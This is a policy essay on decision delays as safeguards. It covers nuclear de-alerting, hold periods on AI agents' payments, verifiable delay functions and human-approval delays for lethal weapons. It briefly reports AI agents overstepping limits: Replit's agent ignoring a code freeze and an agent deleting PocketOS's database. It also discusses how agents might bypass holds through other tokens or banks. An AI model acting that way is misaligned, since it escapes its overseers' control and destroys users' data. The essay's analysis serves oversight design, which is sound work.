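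Two presidents called for lower alert levels before taking office and then kept the missiles on alert. George W. Bush said in 2000 that the United States should take as many weapons as possible off high alert, and Barack Obama promised in 2007 to work on this with Russia. Obama's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of US nuclear policy, rejected the idea on the grounds that such steps could reduce stability in a crisis by "giving an adversary the incentive to attack before 're-alerting' was complete".

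Cartwright and Eugene Habiger, another former head of US Strategic Command, moved in the opposite direction, endorsing de-alerting after they retired. Officials may know something that outsiders don't, or they may find it hard to question a policy they are responsible for, so these changes of mind are weak evidence for either side.

### Deliberate and inadvertent war

Ford distinguishes Type A risk, that a leader deliberately chooses to use nuclear weapons, from Type B risk, that an accident or a false alarm causes a launch. A measure that lowers one risk may raise the other. Supporters and opponents of de-alerting take both seriously, but supporters worry more about false alarms, while opponents worry more about a leader who decides that striking first is the least bad choice.

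Both camps also say they want to give leaders more time. Supporters mean the minutes between a warning and the moment the warheads would land, while opponents mean the days or weeks of a crisis before a leader has to do something that looks like preparing for war.

Suppose a crisis lasts ten days. If the missiles are always ready, the president can leave them alone, but a false alarm on the sixth day would leave only minutes to decide whether to launch. If the missiles take three days to restore, the false alarm is much less dangerous because nobody can launch in response. But a president who fears an attack on the tenth day has to decide by the seventh whether to start restoring them, and the enemy may notice the preparations.

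Countries with ready forces sometimes raise their alert level too. In October 1973 the United States did so to deter the Soviet Union from intervening on Egypt's side in the war with Israel. Because some missiles were already on alert, this was mainly a signal. If no missiles had been on alert, the president might have felt forced to raise the alert level much earlier.

People on both sides of the de-alerting debate dislike launch on warning. Ford notes that Herman Kahn, a prominent US nuclear strategist, considered relying on it basically "irresponsible". Richard Perle, then a US defence official, said in 1982 that it left a leader too little time to make a good decision. Opponents of de-alerting still want to keep the option, mainly because it means an attacker can't count on destroying the missiles in their silos.

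### Reducing the need for a quick launch

In *Nuclear “De-Alerting” and Effective Decision Time* (2010), a summary of the argument, Ford proposes leaving the missiles ready but giving leaders less reason to launch them quickly. He says this could reduce both kinds of risk. The proposal depends on survivable second-strike forces, which are weapons that can survive a nuclear attack and still be used to retaliate. Submarines at sea are the best example, and Russia also has missiles on trucks that can disperse into forests. A president who trusts these forces can wait to see whether any warheads explode.

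The means of commanding nuclear weapons must also survive an attack. According to Blair, whose work Ford draws on, in the early 1970s at least twice as many American weapons could have survived an attack as the United States could have controlled afterwards. The United States planned a network of buried antennas, called Sanguine, to send orders to submarines during a nuclear war. But the Soviet Union was adding warheads so quickly that the network seemed unlikely to survive, and the United States cancelled it.

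Ford argued in 2010 that smaller arsenals had made the problem easier, because an attacker with fewer warheads to spare would find it harder to destroy every command post and transmitter. The US war plan reportedly listed about 16,000 Soviet targets in 1985 and about 2,500 Russian ones in 1995. New START, a treaty then awaiting approval, would limit each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads.

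Brown and Lewis describe one solution, a semi-automatic system called Perimeter that the Soviet Union deployed in 1985. It used missiles that were kept in heavily protected silos and carried radio equipment instead of warheads. These could fly over the damaged country and broadcast the launch order to the surviving nuclear missiles. With such a system, leaders have less reason to launch on a warning, because retaliation can still happen without them. But automating part of the launch order creates a new way for an error to start a war.

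Ford also recommends missile defences. If Russia had been able to shoot down a single incoming missile in 1995, the Norwegian rocket would have given it less reason to consider a nuclear response. Ford concedes that defences good enough to stop a large attack are riskier, because the first country to have them might feel safe enough to strike first.

Survivable forces and command would be useful whether or not a country de-alerts its missiles. If a country adopts Ford's proposal instead of de-alerting, a mistaken launch becomes less tempting, but a frightened president could still order one within minutes.

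Brown and Lewis suggest changing the president's instructions to the military rather than modifying the missiles. The armed forces would plan and practise on the assumption that they would wait days or longer before retaliating, though some would stay on alert. No missile would need re-alerting, so this plan should not start a race to re-alert. But a president could cancel the delay in a crisis, as they could any change in procedure. In guidance issued in 2013, the US government took a small step in this direction by telling the Defense Department to look for ways to reduce the role of launching under attack, while keeping the ability to do it.

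### Would de-alerting make a race worse?

Kristensen and McKinzie call the re-alerting race a "straw man", partly because the United States and Russia already plan to make more weapons ready in a crisis. As of 2012, the United States had four or five submarines on alert, and in a crisis it would probably have sent most of the others to sea. It would also have armed its bombers and moved them to other bases, and it could have added warheads to its missiles. Russia could have seen much of this and might have responded in the same way. Kristensen and McKinzie argue that if such a race is dangerous for de-alerted forces, it is just as dangerous today.

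That claim is too strong. Today each side would start with about 900 warheads on alert, so the side that finishes its preparations first still can't expect to escape retaliation. If no weapons were ready at the start, finishing first could matter much more. Blair similarly argued that forces already on alert could steady a crisis while others were being restored to alert.

The reply works better for partial de-alerting. Kristensen and McKinzie propose starting with two-thirds of the US land-based missiles and all of Russia's SS-19s, an older type. This would leave about 660 US and 700 Russian warheads on alert, still far more than either would need to devastate the other.

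They also argue that a re-alerting race lasting three months would be much better than one lasting three hours. Leaders would certainly have more time to talk, but a small difference in speed also matters more when the work takes months, as the invented race shows.

Wright (2016), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Myth of the “Re-Alerting Race”*, argues that the United States would have no reason to race to re-alert its missiles. Its submarines can deter an attack by themselves, so it could leave its land-based missiles off alert throughout a crisis, and there would be no race. This is a strong argument about what the United States should do, but it doesn't guarantee that a president under pressure would leave hundreds of missiles unusable. It is also less convincing for Russia, which keeps most of its alert warheads on land. Even without a race, a frightened Russia could re-alert alone and alarm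 the United States.

India and Pakistan may be the closest thing to a real test of de-alerting. Kristensen and McKinzie wrote in 2012 that both were thought to store their warheads apart from their missiles. The two countries fought a limited war in 1999 and came close to another in 2001–02, and neither used nuclear weapons. This suggests rivals whose forces are slow to launch can get through a crisis. But two crises are a small sample, and neither country had the large, accurate arsenal that makes American and Russian planners fear a disarming strike.

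### The ten-missile calculation

Even a country that wins the race to re-alert its missiles might not dare to attack. Kristensen and McKinzie imagine two countries with ten missiles each, all in silos and off alert, with ten warheads on each missile. One country restores its missiles first and aims two warheads at each of its rival's silos. This uses only two missiles and leaves 80 warheads in reserve, so a first strike looks tempting.

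Suppose the attack has a 95% chance of destroying each missile. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%. The chance that at least one survives is therefore:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

One surviving missile could hit ten of the attacker's cities. The result depends heavily on how reliable the attack is:

| Chance of destroying each missile | Chance that at least one of ten survives |
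|---|---|
| 90% | 65% |
| 95% | 40% |
| 99% | 10% |

The calculation assumes that each missile survives or is destroyed independently of the others. This may be roughly true of small aiming errors, but a single event could also decide the outcome for all ten. For example, if the attack cut the only link through which the victim could order a launch, the victim could not use any missiles that survived. In the extreme case, where the attack either destroys all ten or misses them all, the chance that any survive is only 5%.

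A 40% chance of losing ten cities should deter almost anyone who expects peace to continue, but a leader in a re-alerting race might not expect that. As Ford notes, Kahn argued that leaders also weigh the risk of not attacking. Ford's example is Japan in 1941, whose leaders knew the dangers of attacking the United States but expected economic strangulation if they did not.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a leader considers suffering a first strike and suffering retaliation equally bad. Attacking brings a 40% risk of retaliation, so waiting is safer as long as the leader puts the chance of an enemy attack below 40%. That estimate would normally be far lower, but it could rise in a crisis, when each side's preparations would push up the other's estimate. Kristensen and McKinzie therefore show that a first strike would be a terrible gamble, but not that a frightened leader would always refuse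 it.

### How many warheads would survive

The earlier estimate that 37 Russian or 88 US silo warheads would survive a surprise attack is based on the actual forces of 2012. Kristensen and McKinzie assumed that all strategic forces were off alert and that the attacker secretly put enough of its own back on alert to attack. They again assumed that the attacker would fire two warheads at each silo. If a silo has a 20% chance of surviving one warhead, for example, it has a 4% chance of surviving two (0.2 × 0.2).

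They used Soviet archive data on Russian missile accuracy to estimate that Russian silos were four times less likely to survive than American ones. The US had 450 silo missiles, most carrying one warhead, so 88 survivors would be a little under a fifth.

A successful attack would also require extensive secret preparation. Kristensen and McKinzie estimate that the United States would need 516 warheads to attack Russia's nuclear forces, and that Russia would need 943 to attack US nuclear forces. Russia had only about 893 on alert at the time. They think it very unlikely that a country could return so many warheads to alert without its rival noticing.

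The 37 and 88 are averages, so an attack could leave more or fewer. They exclude submarines at sea and mobile missiles, so they undercount the forces that could retaliate. They may still overcount the usable silo weapons, because someone would have to restore the surviving missiles after a nuclear attack, perhaps by bringing warheads from damaged storage sites, and a working command system would have to give the order.

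For the United States, there is better evidence in a 2012 Defense Department report, cited by Kristensen and McKinzie. The report considered a Russian surprise attack by forces well above the New START limits and concluded that the United States could still retaliate, mainly because of its submarines at sea. It did not address how well Russia could survive an American attack, which matters just as much in a race to re-alert.

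### What the two sides still disagree about

Much of the dispute depends on whether nuclear weapons only need to deter an attack. Kristensen and McKinzie argue that US plans also aim to destroy an enemy's weapons before it can use them, and this requires speed. But the feared re-alerting race could start without such plans if two governments each believed that waiting could leave them disarmed.

They also disagree about whether commanders could still give orders after an attack. Outsiders can't easily settle this because the most relevant studies are secret. When Kristensen and McKinzie requested one US military study of about 100 de-alerting ideas, the government replied that it had no such document.

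Finally, nobody knows whether a launch on a false alarm or a re-alerting race is more likely. There have been several serious false alarms but no re-alerting race between the United States and Russia. This is only weak evidence for de-alerting, because the two countries have never taken all their missiles off alert and so have never had the chance to race. Partial de-alerting is easier to defend because fewer missiles could be launched on a false alarm, and the forces still on alert leave less to gain from a race. But a false alarm would still be dangerous, since even one mistaken launch could start a nuclear war.

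### Alert policy in 2026

The United States and Russia still appear to keep most of their silo-based missiles ready to launch within minutes. *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (Arms Control Association, August 2026) reported a change in US planning toward limited nuclear war. Plans for such a war do not require hundreds of missiles on alert, but they could strengthen the case for keeping some weapons ready.

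China seems to be moving towards faster launch. In 2012 Kristensen and McKinzie wrote that China was thought to store its warheads apart from its missiles, and warned that US alert forces could push smaller nuclear powers to put their own forces on alert. The US Defense Department has since reported that China is working towards being able to launch on warning. A de-alerting agreement between only the United States and Russia would be harder to defend now than in 2012, because each would also have to consider a third large nuclear power.

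New START, which limited deployed warheads but not how quickly they could be launched, expired in February 2026. Its end does not directly change alert levels, but Ford's hope for command systems that could survive an attack depended partly on shrinking arsenals. If the United States or Russia now adds warheads, the other will have more reason to fear a disarming strike.

Diplomacy has not produced an agreement on readiness. In 2000, members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) listed lower readiness among practical steps towards disarmament. They held their latest review conference in 2026. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds that countries remain divided over disarmament, the spread of nuclear weapons and peaceful nuclear technology.

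The UN General Assembly called for lower readiness in 2007, 2008 and 2010, but its resolutions do not bind the nuclear powers. In 2025 it voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over nuclear command systems that use AI (*NPT Briefing Book 2026*). But a president with full control may still have only minutes to decide. On 3 December 2026 the Assembly voted 148 to 6, with 23 abstentions, to adopt a Japanese resolution on eliminating nuclear weapons (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026), though a country can vote for such a resolution and still keep its own missiles on alert.

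## Verifying that a delay is in force

Rivals can't easily check whether a government has taken its missiles off alert. By 1999 the US Defense Department had studied several ways of de-alerting and rejected them, partly for this reason. Edward Warner, an assistant secretary of defense, told a Senate subcommittee on 14 April that many of the measures were not verifiable (*Statement of the Honorable Edward L. Warner, III*, 1999). Removing warheads from missiles might be verifiable, but Warner called such steps "highly destabilizing in a crisis" because putting the warheads back could set off "a dangerous chain of events".

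Both problems arise from how visible the reversal is. If reversing a change requires trucks and cranes, a rival can see the work, and in a crisis seeing it may cause panic. But a rival gets no warning when an officer can reverse the change at a keyboard, because there is nothing to see.

Warner's objection mattered most for missiles that the United States wanted to keep. In 1997 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin had agreed to deactivate, by removing warheads or by other agreed means, the missiles due for elimination under START II, an arms treaty that never took effect. Nobody expected to need those missiles again, so a rush to restore them was unlikely.

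In 1998 the two presidents chose a different remedy for the missiles that stayed. They agreed to share data on launches, run a joint warning centre in Moscow and work out a system for announcing launches in advance. These measures would have made false alarms less likely without slowing any missile, but the centre never opened.

### What an inspector could see

The main methods of de-alerting differ both in what they leave for an inspector to see and in how long they take to undo. The times below come from Kristensen and McKinzie for the target setting and from Blair for the rest:

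| Change | What an inspector could check | Time to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Missile aimed at the open ocean | Almost nothing, because the target is data in a computer | Minutes |
| Launch circuit switched off in the silo | The switch, and a seal that shows whether anyone has moved it since the last visit | About 24 hours for most of the force, less for one missile |
| Warhead stored near its missile | The stored warhead, the unarmed missile and the vehicles that would reunite them | Days to weeks |
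| Warhead in a central depot | The depot's contents and everything that leaves it | Weeks to months |

To check a missile's target setting, an inspector would have to read the missile's computer, which no country is likely to allow. Even if one did, the crew could reload the old target before the inspector left the base. In 2000 the five nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty declared that none of their weapons were targeted at any state. Kristensen and McKinzie point out that the five left this pledge out of their joint statement in 2010. Outsiders could not tell whether any setting had changed.

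Verification also has to be fast enough. A rival's warning time is the time needed to reverse the change minus the time the rival takes to notice. If crews need 24 hours to switch the launch circuits back on, a monthly inspection will usually give no warning, while a seal that reports by radio every hour gives about 23 hours. Warheads that take a week to return could be safe enough with daily satellite photographs.

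Inspectors can check a random sample of silos rather than all of them. If they check 20 out of 450 and the country has secretly restored 45 missiles, they have about an 88% chance of finding at least one. If it has restored only five, the chance is about 20%. Sampling is therefore likely to expose preparations for a disarming attack, which would need hundreds of warheads, but it can't rule out a few ready missiles, which would be enough for a mistaken launch.

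Some changes are hard to classify. NATO's bombs are already in vaults beneath their aircraft, so crews could in theory load them out of sight. Kristensen and McKinzie think other activity at the base would probably reveal the loading. The US Air Force planned to be able to return the B-1B bomber to nuclear duty within six months. Kristensen and McKinzie expect that this would have been highly visible to Russia.

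The EastWest Institute argues that too much attention to verifying technical measures gives opponents "an easy argument" for doing nothing. It would rather both countries changed their plans so that they no longer rely on launching before an attack lands. Countries have acted without inspections before. In 1991 President Bush acted on short-range weapons without negotiating, because he thought talks would only keep them in service longer, and the Soviet Union responded with similar steps. But both countries still had thousands of other weapons, so neither risked much if the other cheated. With deeper de-alerting, a broken promise would be far more dangerous.

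Verification has become harder since then. The United States and Russia stopped inspecting each other's long-range missiles under New START in 2020, and they lost the right to do so when the treaty expired.

### Submarines at sea

At the 1999 hearing, the head of US Strategic Command also testified that about two-thirds of the country's missile submarines were at sea at any time, "under relaxed conditions of alertness" (Mies, 1999, *Statement of Admiral Richard W. Mies, United States Navy*). The navy had 18 of these submarines with 24 missiles each, so roughly 12 submarines carrying 288 missiles were at sea. Russia could not verify that they were on relaxed alert.

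An inspector can visit a silo without making it easier to attack, because its position is already known. A submarine survives by hiding, and an inspection at sea would reveal where it is. A seal that reported by radio might also reveal the submarine's position.

Inspectors could instead visit the submarine in port before departure and confirm that the missile tubes lacked the electronic devices that Blair proposed leaving out. But they would struggle to prove that the crew had no spares elsewhere on board. Seals on the tubes would show tampering only when the submarine returned, perhaps two or three months later, so by the earlier subtraction they would give no warning.

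Leaving the warheads on shore would be easier to verify, but the submarine would lose its value as a weapon that can survive an attack. It would have to return to port to re-arm, and Mies said submarines in port offer "an extremely lucrative target". Britain's promise that its submarine needs days of notice to fire avoids this danger, but nobody outside the British government can check it.

A country might accept another country's submarines without verifying that a delay is in force on them, because it sees them as mainly for retaliation. This is less reassuring to Russia, because the Trident II missile is accurate enough to threaten missile silos.

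### Four claims about an agent's delay

A company that says it holds its AI agent's payments for an hour also makes a promise that outsiders can't see. The promise contains four claims, and evidence for one of them may be worth little for the others:

| Claim | Useful evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The delay exists | A harmless test payment waits an hour | Other payments may take another route |
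| It covers every route | Every payment the bank made matches one that the hold released | A route that nobody has used yet leaves no record |
| Nobody can switch it off quickly | A test shows that changing the setting also takes an hour | Someone may have emergency access that the test missed |
| Someone uses the time | Reviewers stop most of the bad payments that testers slip in | Real errors may look different |

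A system can pass a test for whether a delay exists even if some ways of taking the action bypass it. Anyone who had deleted a volume through Railway's website before April 2026 would have seen a real 48-hour hold, but would not have discovered that the API was unprotected.

Coverage is the hardest claim to prove because the auditor must show that no action bypasses the hold. Comparing records provides partial evidence. If an auditor draws 300 payments at random from the bank's statement and finds all 300 in the hold's log, the share that bypassed the hold is probably below 1%, because at 1% a sample of that size would contain no bypassed payments only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But past records can't reveal a route that hasn't been used yet, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database may have been the first to use that token for a deletion. To find such a route beforehand,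 the auditor has to list every password and token the agent could reach and test what each one allows.

The time needed to switch off a delay corresponds to the time needed to re-alert a missile. If an administrator can cancel an hour's hold in one second, the hold protects against the agent only as long as the agent can't act as that administrator. Compound's timelock handles this well by requiring any proposal to shorten the wait to go through the existing wait first. Anyone can read the length of that wait in the protocol's public code. For agents in general, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends "constraints and guardrails that agents cannot override" and a ban on agents changing their own privileges.

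Users can also remove a wait gradually by granting permanent approvals. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes the permissions in CodeBuddy, a coding agent made by Tencent. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, but approval for a shell command can be permanent for that command or project. After a few months of permanent approvals, an agent may rarely have to wait, even though nobody decided to turn the prompts off. CodeBuddy can prompt the user again if a later command looks suspicious, for example if a familiar download command also writes an unexpected file. An auditor should still check the accumulated approvals as well as the original settings.

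IMDA suggests checking whether reviewers use the delay by tracking how often they reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate or a very short response time may mean that people approve without reading. Both measures are easy to collect but, like Claude Code's approval rates, hard to interpret. Planted bad requests, which Reid and colleagues also suggest, are better evidence because the tester knows that reviewers should reject them.

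### Who enforces the wait

A delay is weakest when it exists only in the agent's instructions. Replit's agent ignored a code freeze that was set this way. IMDA recommends that organisations use fixed rules in the surrounding system, especially for riskier actions. For example, they can block a tool instead of telling the agent not to use it.

A hold in the software that runs the agent is stronger, but an agent that can edit files or run commands may be able to change the hold's settings or reach the bank by another path. Outsiders also have to trust the company's account of its own software, much as Russia had to trust Mies.

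The bank, cloud host or exchange that receives an action is better placed than the company running the agent to show that a delay is in force. A payment has no effect until the bank makes it, so a hold at the bank can cover every agent, script and person with access to the account. The bank's records are also more convincing to an outsider than the company's own, because the company can't edit them.

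Enforcement by the receiving party can still have gaps, as Railway's did. A bank can delay only its own payments, so an agent with accounts at two banks might use the faster one. The bank also doesn't know what the user asked for. It can hold a €5,000 payment to a new supplier, but only someone at the paying company can tell that the order should have been €500.

One of IMDA's case studies combines the two approaches. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll:

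1. Before each run, the human resources director issues a signed digital permission. It states which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer.
2. A protected area of the computer's hardware holds the salaries and bank details, which the agent never sees.
3. Every action by the agent goes through this hardware, which blocks anything outside the permission.
4. The hardware records each step, including the blocked ones, in a log designed to reveal tampering.

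The case study doesn't mention a delay, but the same design could enforce one if the permission also stated the earliest time for the transfer. The agent could not get around that limit by persuasion. But if the agent found a password for the company's bank account, it could pay people without going through the hardware. To prevent this, the bank would have to refuse any transfer that lacked the hardware's signature.

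### A mathematical proof that time has passed

Cryptographers have a way to prove a wait without relying on anyone's clock. In *Verifiable Delay Functions* (2018), Boneh, Bonneau, Bünz and Fisch defined a calculation that takes a set number of steps, one after another, but whose result anyone can check quickly. Krzysztof Pietrzak and Benjamin Wesolowski each published a practical version the same year, based on repeated squaring. Applied to an agent's payment, it would work like this:

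1. The bank and the company agree on a very large number N and a number of steps T.
2. When the agent requests a payment, the bank replies with a fresh random number. A fixed formula turns the request and the random number into a starting number x.
3. A computer squares x, divides by N and keeps the remainder. It squares that remainder, and so on, T times. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers would finish no sooner than one.
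4. The computer sends the bank the final result, y, with a short proof.
5. The bank checks the proof, which takes a tiny fraction of the time, and makes the payment.

With N = 77, x = 2 and T = 4, the remainders are 4, 16, 25 and 9, so y = 9. Four squarings amount to raising 2 to the power of 16. To check the result by Wesolowski's method, the bank picks a random prime number, say 5, and notes that 16 = 3 × 5 + 1. The company sends 2³ = 8 as its proof. The bank then calculates:

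8⁵ × 2¹ = 65,536, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 77

This matches y. The check saves nothing with four steps, but with billions of steps the bank still needs only a short calculation.

The factors of N must stay unknown. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can work out almost at once that a million squarings of 2 also end at 9. Real systems therefore either use an N with hundreds of digits, which several parties create together so that none of them learns its factors, or use a different kind of mathematics that has no such shortcut.

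The proof shows that a certain number of steps took place, and the minimum wait depends on how fast a computer can do them. If those steps take an hour on the fastest known chip and someone builds one three times as fast, the guaranteed wait falls to 20 minutes. The random number in the second step prevents the company from running the calculation in advance for a hundred possible payments and later submitting the one it wanted.

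The proof can't show that no faster route exists, because it covers only one calculation for one request, and a payment that bypassed the system would have no proof. The bank can block such payments by refusing any that lack a proof, but then the protection comes from the bank's refusal, and a bank that its customers trust could enforce the same delay with an ordinary clock. Verifiable delay functions are therefore most useful when the parties have nobody they all trust to keep time. The proof also can't show that anyone looked at the payment during the hour.

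### Delays in an agreement between rivals

Two countries that agreed to slow down some of their AI agents would have nobody they both trusted to check compliance. Researchers have proposed ways to verify international agreements on AI, mostly for rules about training and deploying large models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches. One relies on security features built into AI chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. According to the paper, many of the technologies have yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

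*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second processor to each AI chip. This processor would monitor what the chip does and could enforce agreed rules, and a protective enclosure would guard both against tampering.

Hardware of this kind might confirm that a delay exists. A chip could produce a signed fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and inspectors could compare this with the fingerprint of a version that includes the delay. They would also learn if someone replaced the software later, which would help them check the claim about switching off.

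Coverage would be much harder to confirm. An agent's action takes effect at a bank, a server or a weapon, usually far from the chip that runs the model. The country could also run a copy of the model on chips that nobody monitors. A device on a data centre's outgoing network connection could measure how long messages wait, but most traffic is encrypted, so the device could not easily tell an order from a web search. Letting inspectors read the traffic would expose secrets, a problem similar to the one with submarines.

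Whistleblowers may be the best source on how people handle the delay in practice. An employee can report that operators routinely skip the hold or approve everything in seconds, which neither a chip nor a network device would reveal. But if a government punishes whistleblowers severely, employees may never come forward.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. The people in charge must be able to monitor the system, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets no waiting time, so the 600-second delay in Besanson's purchasing system is a design choice. A regulator could argue that some high-risk systems need a hold or a recovery window, because nobody can reverse a payment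 without one. But the duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a company would have ample grounds to disagree.

The closest thing to a required delay is a rule for systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is staged commitment, though both people could confirm the match within seconds. The rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum authorities where the law considers it disproportionate.

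Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for many systems in August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An ordinary coding agent like the one at PocketOS would probably not count as high-risk.

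The same amendments give the EU's AI Office the power to inspect some systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Its officials can visit premises, examine data and records, take copies and question staff. They could use these powers to compare a hold's log with the actions that took effect, once there is a duty to check.

Official guidance on agents is more specific than Article 14, but companies don't have to follow it. Conventus Law says Singapore's framework adds to the country's existing non-binding guidance. IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments. If no reviewer can be reached, the system should refuse the action.

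CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released the Australian-led guidance on 1 May with five other agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance warns that agents can act faster than people can monitor them, and recommends live monitoring, mandatory approval at decision points and ways to reverse actions. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the guidance's advice to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". For Australian government bodies, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* also calls for kill switches and a way to restore the last safe state.

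An organisation could meet most of these recommendations with an approval prompt that its staff answer in two seconds. IMDA's advice to treat very short response times as a warning sign is the closest to a check on whether people use the time they have.

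## A five-second minimum for lethal decisions and the cost of waiting

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US policy group, wants Congress to stop people from approving lethal attacks almost instantly. In ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik proposes requiring a delay of at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack.

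US policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over weapons, but it doesn't specify how long that judgment should take. Viteznik imagines an intelligence officer on a destroyer, looking at a screen that identifies a hostile attack boat with 94% confidence. The officer has time to read the number, but not to ask whether the radio signal behind it came from the boat in the picture. The officer approves the strike, and the system logs a human approval.

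Viteznik bases the proposed five-second minimum on three other thresholds. People need about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation. Their understanding improves until about seven seconds and then levels off. From about ten seconds, waiting starts to have real drawbacks. Commanders could require a longer delay where many civilians are nearby or the target is ambiguous.

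Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, though ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) adds that they would have to notify Congress. The rule would also exempt systems that intercept incoming munitions, such as Trophy, which protects vehicles by destroying anti-tank rockets within milliseconds.

ARI also wants it to be the norm for weapons to wait for a person's approval. Such a weapon doesn't attack if the operator doesn't respond, so the five-second minimum would limit how quickly the operator can approve an attack without limiting how long they can think about it.

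### What the driving studies measured

The three- and seven-second figures come mainly from research on automated cars that hand control back to a driver. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people animated views from a car on a three-lane road. Each view lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. People then placed the surrounding cars on a map and marked which were faster or slower than their own. Extra time stopped helping at different points:

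| What people had to judge | When extra time stopped helping |
|---|---|
| Which lane each car was in | About 3 seconds |
| How many cars there were | About 7 seconds |
| How far away each car was | About 12 seconds |
| Whether each car was faster or slower | Still improving at 20 seconds |

These results fit Viteznik's range only for the simpler judgements. No participant saw a five-second view, so the study doesn't show how five seconds compares with three or seven. Lu and colleagues declined to recommend a general time for drivers because it depends too much on the traffic. They warned that their results may be too low, since the participants were not distracted and knew what they would have to do.

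Judging speed is probably closest to what a weapons operator needs, because it helps predict where a target is going. Viteznik describes prediction as the last of three stages of awareness, after noticing objects and understanding what they mean together. If people's speed judgments are still improving after 20 seconds, five seconds is very short.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, gives another reason to doubt a single fixed time. It reports that drivers take 2.72 seconds on average to resume control, but the averages in individual studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A fixed time is also too short for drivers who take far longer than average. Liang and colleagues recommend predicting how long each driver will need and adding a margin. But a warning that comes too early can also be dangerous, because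 drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

The 2.72 seconds ends when the driver first deliberately steers or brakes, so it measures how soon people act, which may be before they understand the situation.

These studies apply only partly to weapons. A driver can see the road and is taking back a familiar task, while a weapons operator may see only a symbol showing how software has interpreted the scene. Looking longer helps only if the symbol changes or the operator can check another source. The driving research supports the claim that a second or two is too little, but it can't show that five seconds is enough.

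The ten-second figure has weaker support. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) asked 24 people to play infantry soldiers in a simulation. Each had a device that showed where friendly troops were. When the positions on the device were ten seconds out of date, players shot more of their own side, even if they knew about the lag.

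That experiment tested the effect of old information, not of waiting, so it doesn't show that a ten-second pause does harm. It does suggest checking the target again just before firing, because a jet flying at 250 metres a second travels more than a kilometre in five seconds.

### The Patriot and the Tornado

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. ARI states that the Patriot's operator had less than ten seconds between detecting the jet and the missile hitting it, and concludes that this was too little time for a person to overrule the machine.

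The British inquiry contradicts this. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry had the jet's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements, so its figure is probably more reliable.

The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, because the jet's descent matched the very broad criteria for one. The Tornado also didn't respond to the automatic identification signal, probably because of a power failure that its crew could not see. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had poor information about the surrounding airspace. The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

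A five-second minimum would probably have changed nothing, because the crew already had about a minute. But the inquiry found that if they had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. A longer delay might therefore have saved the Tornado. It would also have been risky, because the crew believed a missile was flying straight at them.

ARI's exemption for incoming munitions is also a problem because it relies on the classification that the delay is supposed to give people time to check. The computer had classified the Tornado as an incoming munition, so the five-second rule might not have applied. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* describes a similar error in December 2024, when a US Navy ship shot down an American jet it had mistaken for a Houthi missile. Congress could reduce this problem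 by exempting only named short-range systems such as Trophy.

After the Tornado shootdown, US commanders tried to add a delay. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, explains how it failed.

1. Commanders left the system in automatic mode, in which it fires unless someone stops it, but put the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before any shot.
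2. Radar interference then made the system report a ballistic missile that didn't exist.
3. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them.
4. Because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired at once.
5. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, but it did find a US Navy F-18, and destroyed it.

This was a form of staged commitment, but one command both prepared the weapon and fired it. The officer thought another step would follow. A separate command to fire would have kept the second look commanders wanted.

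The US Air Force then required Patriot crews to wait for its specific approval before firing, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for crews to get approval, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for it to intercept.

### A rival that does not wait

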